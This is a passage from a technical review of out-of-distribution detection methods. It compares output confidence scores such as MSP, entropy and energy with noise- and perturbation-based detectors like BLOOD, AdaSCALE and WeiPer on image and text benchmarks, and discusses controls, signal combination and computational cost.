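| ImageNet, far-OOD, ResNet-50 | random changes to the last weights | MSP | 0.852 | 0.893 |
| False answers on GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | noise in the upper layers | answer entropy | 0.765 | 0.827 |

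Only the methods in the dropout rows and the last row add randomness to hidden layers, and the last row concerns false answers instead of OOD inputs. The dropout rows therefore come closest to testing whether internal noise improves on the output alone. The output-based score is the entropy of a single prediction, and the dropout score is the entropy of the average prediction over 30 runs. Dropout raised the average AUROC by only 0.7 points with RoBERTa and 0.3 with ELECTRA, and it lowered AUROC on three of the eight datasets for each model. Replacing entropy with energy raised the average more, with no extra computation.

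### Where BLOOD wins and loses

With ELECTRA, BLOOD's last map beat MSP, entropy and energy on seven of the eight datasets. Its lead was largest on patents, where it scored 0.967 and energy scored 0.846. With RoBERTa, it beat all three on only three datasets, and on newsgroups it scored 0.720 against 0.827 for energy. Choosing the best output score for each dataset after seeing the results slightly favors the output scores, but energy alone also had a higher average than BLOOD's last map with RoBERTa.

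BLOOD did worst when the classification task was easy. After Jelenić and colleagues reduced three datasets to two classes each, at least one output score beat BLOOD in five of the six tests. With ELECTRA on patents, BLOOD scored 0.717 and MSP 0.932. The researchers suggest that with only two classes, fewer in-distribution texts are ambiguous, so high output uncertainty is a more reliable sign of an unfamiliar text.

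Which detector did better also depended on the type of shift. When half of the newsgroups were left out of training, entropy detected them with an AUROC of 0.695 on RoBERTa, compared with 0.616 for BLOOD. On ELECTRA, MSP beat BLOOD by less than 0.01. BLOOD did better when a model trained on film reviews was tested on Yelp reviews, scoring 0.627 to MSP's 0.543 on RoBERTa and 0.594 to 0.430 on ELECTRA.

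MSP fell below chance on the Yelp reviews because ELECTRA was more confident on them than on the film reviews. Jelenić and colleagues attribute this to the Yelp reviews being longer and so containing more clues to the sentiment, and the models did classify them more accurately. The Yelp reviews still belong to the classes the models were trained on, so MSP's apparent failure is partly correct behavior. BLOOD is better for detecting a change in the source of the texts, while the output scores are better for detecting a new class.

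### AdaSCALE on ImageNet

Regmi published image results in January 2026 for near-OOD and far-OOD data separately. The AUROCs below are averages over two networks for each CIFAR dataset and eight for ImageNet.

| ID data | OOD data | MSP | Energy | AdaSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.891 | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.909 | 0.918 | 0.927 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.802 | 0.811 | 0.814 |
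| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.768 | 0.790 | 0.811 |
| ImageNet | near | 0.703 | 0.697 | 0.805 |
| ImageNet | far | 0.851 | 0.833 | 0.927 |

Regmi did not test plain entropy. The closest substitute is GEN, a modified form of entropy. In the 2023 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, GEN reached 0.769 on near-OOD and 0.898 on far-OOD images with an ImageNet ResNet-50, compared with 0.760 and 0.852 for MSP.

Energy beats MSP on the CIFAR datasets but not on average on ImageNet, mainly because it does badly on the two transformers. On far-OOD images with Swin-B, energy scored 0.640 and MSP scored 0.820. A noise method tested only against energy on a transformer would therefore look better than it should. Comparing it with the best output score for that network avoids this problem.

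AdaSCALE's reported gains over OptFS, a detector that reshapes activations with a fixed step-like function, are relative percentages. On near-OOD images, average FPR95 fell from 71.91% with OptFS to 61.17% with AdaSCALE, a drop of 10.74 percentage points that the paper reports as 14.94%. On far-OOD images, it fell from 38.25% to 29.96%, a drop of 8.29 points, reported as 21.67%. The far-OOD result comes from a second version of AdaSCALE that scales the logits instead of the activations. However, OptFS did slightly better than the activation version on far-OOD images with both transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B.

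AdaSCALE's final score is still an energy score, so these figures are not a comparison between a sensitivity-based score and an output-based one. The response to the changed pixels can be compared directly with energy, and with ResNet-50 it did almost 8 points better on near-OOD images but 20 points worse on far-OOD images.

The near-OOD advantage may come from one dataset, ImageNet-O. Its creators selected images that a ResNet-50 labels with high confidence, which puts any confidence score at a disadvantage on that network. MSP averaged an AUROC of 0.602 over Regmi's three near-OOD sets, which include ImageNet-O, and 0.760 in the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, which uses only the other two. If both tested the same ResNet-50, MSP's AUROC on ImageNet-O was about 0.29, far below chance. The response alone averaged 0.723 over all three sets, less than MSP's average on the other two.

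### Random changes to the last layer's weights

*WeiPer* adds a random vector to each class's weight vector in the final linear map. The random vector is about twice as long as the weight vector, and the method repeats the addition 100 times with new random vectors. Its simplest score is the average maximum softmax probability (MSP) over the 100 altered maps. This score beat ordinary MSP by 0.7 to 4.1 points in all eight tests, which covered near-OOD and far-OOD images for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two ImageNet networks.

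This score measures average confidence under the changes, not how much the confidence varies. A short calculation also suggests that the random vectors are dispensable. If h is the vector of penultimate activations and δ the relative length of the random vector, an altered logit is

wᵀh + δ‖w‖‖h‖u

where u is the component of a random unit vector along h. The distribution of u is the same for every input. With enough repetitions, the average MSP therefore depends on the input only through its clean logits and the length of h. A detector could combine these two quantities directly, without any noise.

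A more elaborate version reached 0.801 on near-OOD and 0.955 on far-OOD images with ResNet-50. It makes one histogram of an input's altered logits and another of its ordinary penultimate activations, then compares each with the corresponding average histogram for the training data. The second histogram involves no perturbation, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to the weight changes. With ViT-B/16, this version scored 0.750 and 0.903, below the 0.801 and 0.926 of RMDS, which measures distances between clean activations.

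### Entropy and dropout as predictors of error

Mi and colleagues compared plain softmax entropy with Monte Carlo dropout on three classification tasks. They used eight dropout runs and tried several locations for the dropout layer. The table gives each score's correlation with the network's loss, averaged over each image for pixel-labeling tasks.

| Task | Entropy | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
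| Labeling the pixels of street scenes | 0.928 | 0.718 |
| Marking structures in microscope images | 0.964 | 0.881 |
| Classifying CIFAR-100 images | 0.669 | 0.537 |

Entropy did better than the noise method in all three comparisons. The gap was wider for single pixels, where entropy scored 0.502 against 0.209 on the street scenes. This is one reason the noise method was developed for regression, where the network outputs a number without any probabilities. In classification, the output already contains an estimate of uncertainty that requires no extra computation.

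The comparison is limited as evidence about OOD detection. Entropy and loss are computed from the same probabilities, and both are low when a prediction is confident and correct, so some correlation is built in. An OOD image has no correct label, so this loss is undefined for it. The dropout score comes from only eight runs, so sampling error weakens it. The results still set a high standard for noise as a detector of a classifier's ordinary errors.

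### Is the gain from the noise or from the layer?

A noise test at a hidden layer differs from MSP both in adding noise and in using information from inside the network. Comparing it with detectors that use hidden layers without noise separates these effects. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2025) applies the energy formula to each layer's activations as if they were logits, and reports the best hidden layer for each OOD dataset.

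For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the best hidden layer reached 0.903 on near-OOD and 0.960 on far-OOD images, while energy at the logits reached 0.876 and 0.912. These gains are as large as many of the gains from perturbations. Across three architectures and four ID datasets, the best hidden layer beat the logits in 16 of 24 comparisons. The largest gain was from 0.652 to 0.852, for an EfficientNet-B7 on near-OOD images for ImageNet.

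These figures are upper limits, because Guglielmo and Masana used the true ID and OOD labels to pick both the layer and the score direction. Some of the best layers gave OOD images lower energy than ID images, so the score direction can reverse between layers even without noise. Even so, the best hidden layer sometimes scored lower than the logits. For CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, it reached 0.716 on near-OOD images, against 0.809 for the logits.

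Without the labels, the advantage disappeared. Three methods combined the energies of all layers into one vector and measured its distance from the vectors of training images. The best averaged 0.851 on near-OOD and 0.890 on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10, below the logits on both. A noise test has the same hidden advantage if its injection layer is chosen using the test data.

In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested large pretrained image models. They passed each layer's activations through the model's final projection or classification head and computed a confidence score from the result. Single intermediate layers rarely beat the last one. These results may differ from Guglielmo and Masana's because the head was trained only on the last layer's activations, while the energy formula needs no head.

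Averaging the scores of several layers worked better for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but helped ordinary supervised transformers very little. The baseline for CLIP was a score similar to MSP, based on how well an image matches each class name. To choose layers without OOD data, Meza De la Jara and colleagues tried combinations on unlabeled ID images and kept the one whose scores were most concentrated. With ImageNet as ID data and CLIP ViT-B/16, average AUROC rose from 0.908 to 0.935. It rose from 0.862 to 0.948 on textures but fell from 0.926 to 0.897 on scenes from the SUN dataset.

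For text, distance in activation space is an even stronger noise-free detector. In the BLOOD experiments, the distance between a text's activations and the nearest class of training texts had an average AUROC of 0.925 with RoBERTa and 0.900 with ELECTRA, while BLOOD's score from the last map averaged 0.806 and 0.870. BLOOD's main practical advantage over the distance method is that it doesn't need the training data.

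AdaSCALE includes an experiment that is close to the right control. Regmi replaced the response to the changed pixels with the sum of the unchanged image's largest activations and kept the rest of the detector the same. These are the results with ResNet-50.

| How the scaling adapts to the image | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed setting (SCALE) | 0.742 | 0.954 | 67.8% |
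| Clean activations only | 0.762 | 0.957 | 65.1% |
| Clean activations and response to the change | 0.787 | 0.961 | 58.9% |

Clean activations account for 2.0 of the 4.5 points gained on near-OOD images, and the response to the perturbation adds the other 2.5. On far-OOD images, the response adds only 0.4 points. The 2.5-point gain is the clearest sign in these comparisons that a perturbation can improve detection beyond a clean pass alone. But the result comes from one network, and Regmi tuned the other settings for the version with the response.

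Inputs with the same activations at the injection layer have the same true sensitivity, so a powerful enough detector could compute that sensitivity from the activations without noise. Injecting noise can still be useful because it estimates the sensitivity without training another network, and because simple scores such as energy or distance may not capture it.

A proper control would therefore compare noise sensitivity with simple clean scores from the same layer. For each image, the experimenter would record the best output score, the length of the activations at the injection layer, their distance from the training activations, and the noise sensitivity. A small model fitted on validation data would combine the first three, and a second model would combine all four. If the second has a higher AUROC on new OOD datasets, the noise adds information that these clean scores lack. The experimenter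 would also need to choose layers and settings for the clean detectors from as wide a range as for the noise detector, or the comparison would favor the noise.

### When combining the signals helps

Combining two scores can improve detection if both contain useful information and they make different mistakes. If two scores each have an AUROC of 0.75, with normally distributed values of equal spread, their sum has an AUROC of 0.83 when their random variation is independent and 0.75 when it is identical. The weighting also matters, because adding an independent score that performs at chance, with equal weight, to one of these scores lowers the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.68.

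On near-OOD images, the response to perturbation and SCALE are each moderately good detectors, and AdaSCALE does better by combining them. Adding the spread under dropout to ordinary statistics also helped in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, but adding noise barely improved a language model's predictive entropy on TriviaQA.

Combining detectors can also make detection worse. This happened when Javid and colleagues tested a CIFAR-100 model on house numbers, because reconstruction error ranked the house numbers as more familiar than the CIFAR-100 images. Combining BLOOD with entropy looks promising because BLOOD is better at detecting changes of style and entropy is better at detecting new classes, but Jelenić and colleagues did not test them together.

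### Cost, access and tuning

Jelenić and colleagues sort detectors by what they require. A black-box detector needs only the model's outputs, a white-box detector also needs the weights, and an open-box detector needs the training data or control over training. MSP and entropy work on a black-box model if it returns probabilities, and energy works if it returns logits. Injecting noise into a hidden layer requires changing the activations, which users can't do if they can reach the model only through a company's interface.

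| Detector | Access | Extra computation per input | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, entropy, energy | outputs | almost none | none |
| ODIN | gradients | one backward and one forward pass | temperature, step size |
| Noise at one layer | activations | K runs of the later layers | layer, strength, K, direction |
| BLOOD | weights | 50 derivative calculations per map | which map |
| AdaSCALE | activations, a few ID images | one more forward pass, plus gradients if used | two percentiles per network |
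| Random changes to the last weights, full version | activations, last weights, training data | 100 copies of the last layer | six |
| Energy at a hidden layer | activations | almost none | layer, direction |

All of these detectors also need ID data to set a threshold. Regmi found that AdaSCALE takes 2.91 times as long to run as SCALE when it uses gradients to choose the pixels, and 1.56 times as long when it chooses them at random. Setting its scale with ten ID images instead of 5,000 lowered near-OOD AUROC by less than half a point.

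For an ImageNet ResNet-50, *WeiPer*'s 100 altered copies of the last layer take about 205 million multiplications, roughly 5% of a forward pass. The full method took 882 seconds on the ImageNet test data, while a detector that searches for the nearest training activations took 14,507 seconds. Changing only the last layer is thus much faster than rerunning most of the network, but it requires more tuning. *WeiPer* searched 3,600 combinations of six settings using the benchmark's validation images.

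Injecting noise at one hidden layer involves fewer settings, but the choice of layer and direction can matter more than any of those six. MSP has no such settings, so users can usually get close to its published AUROC on similar data. A perturbation method reaches its published AUROC only if the settings chosen in advance also suit the OOD inputs it receives.
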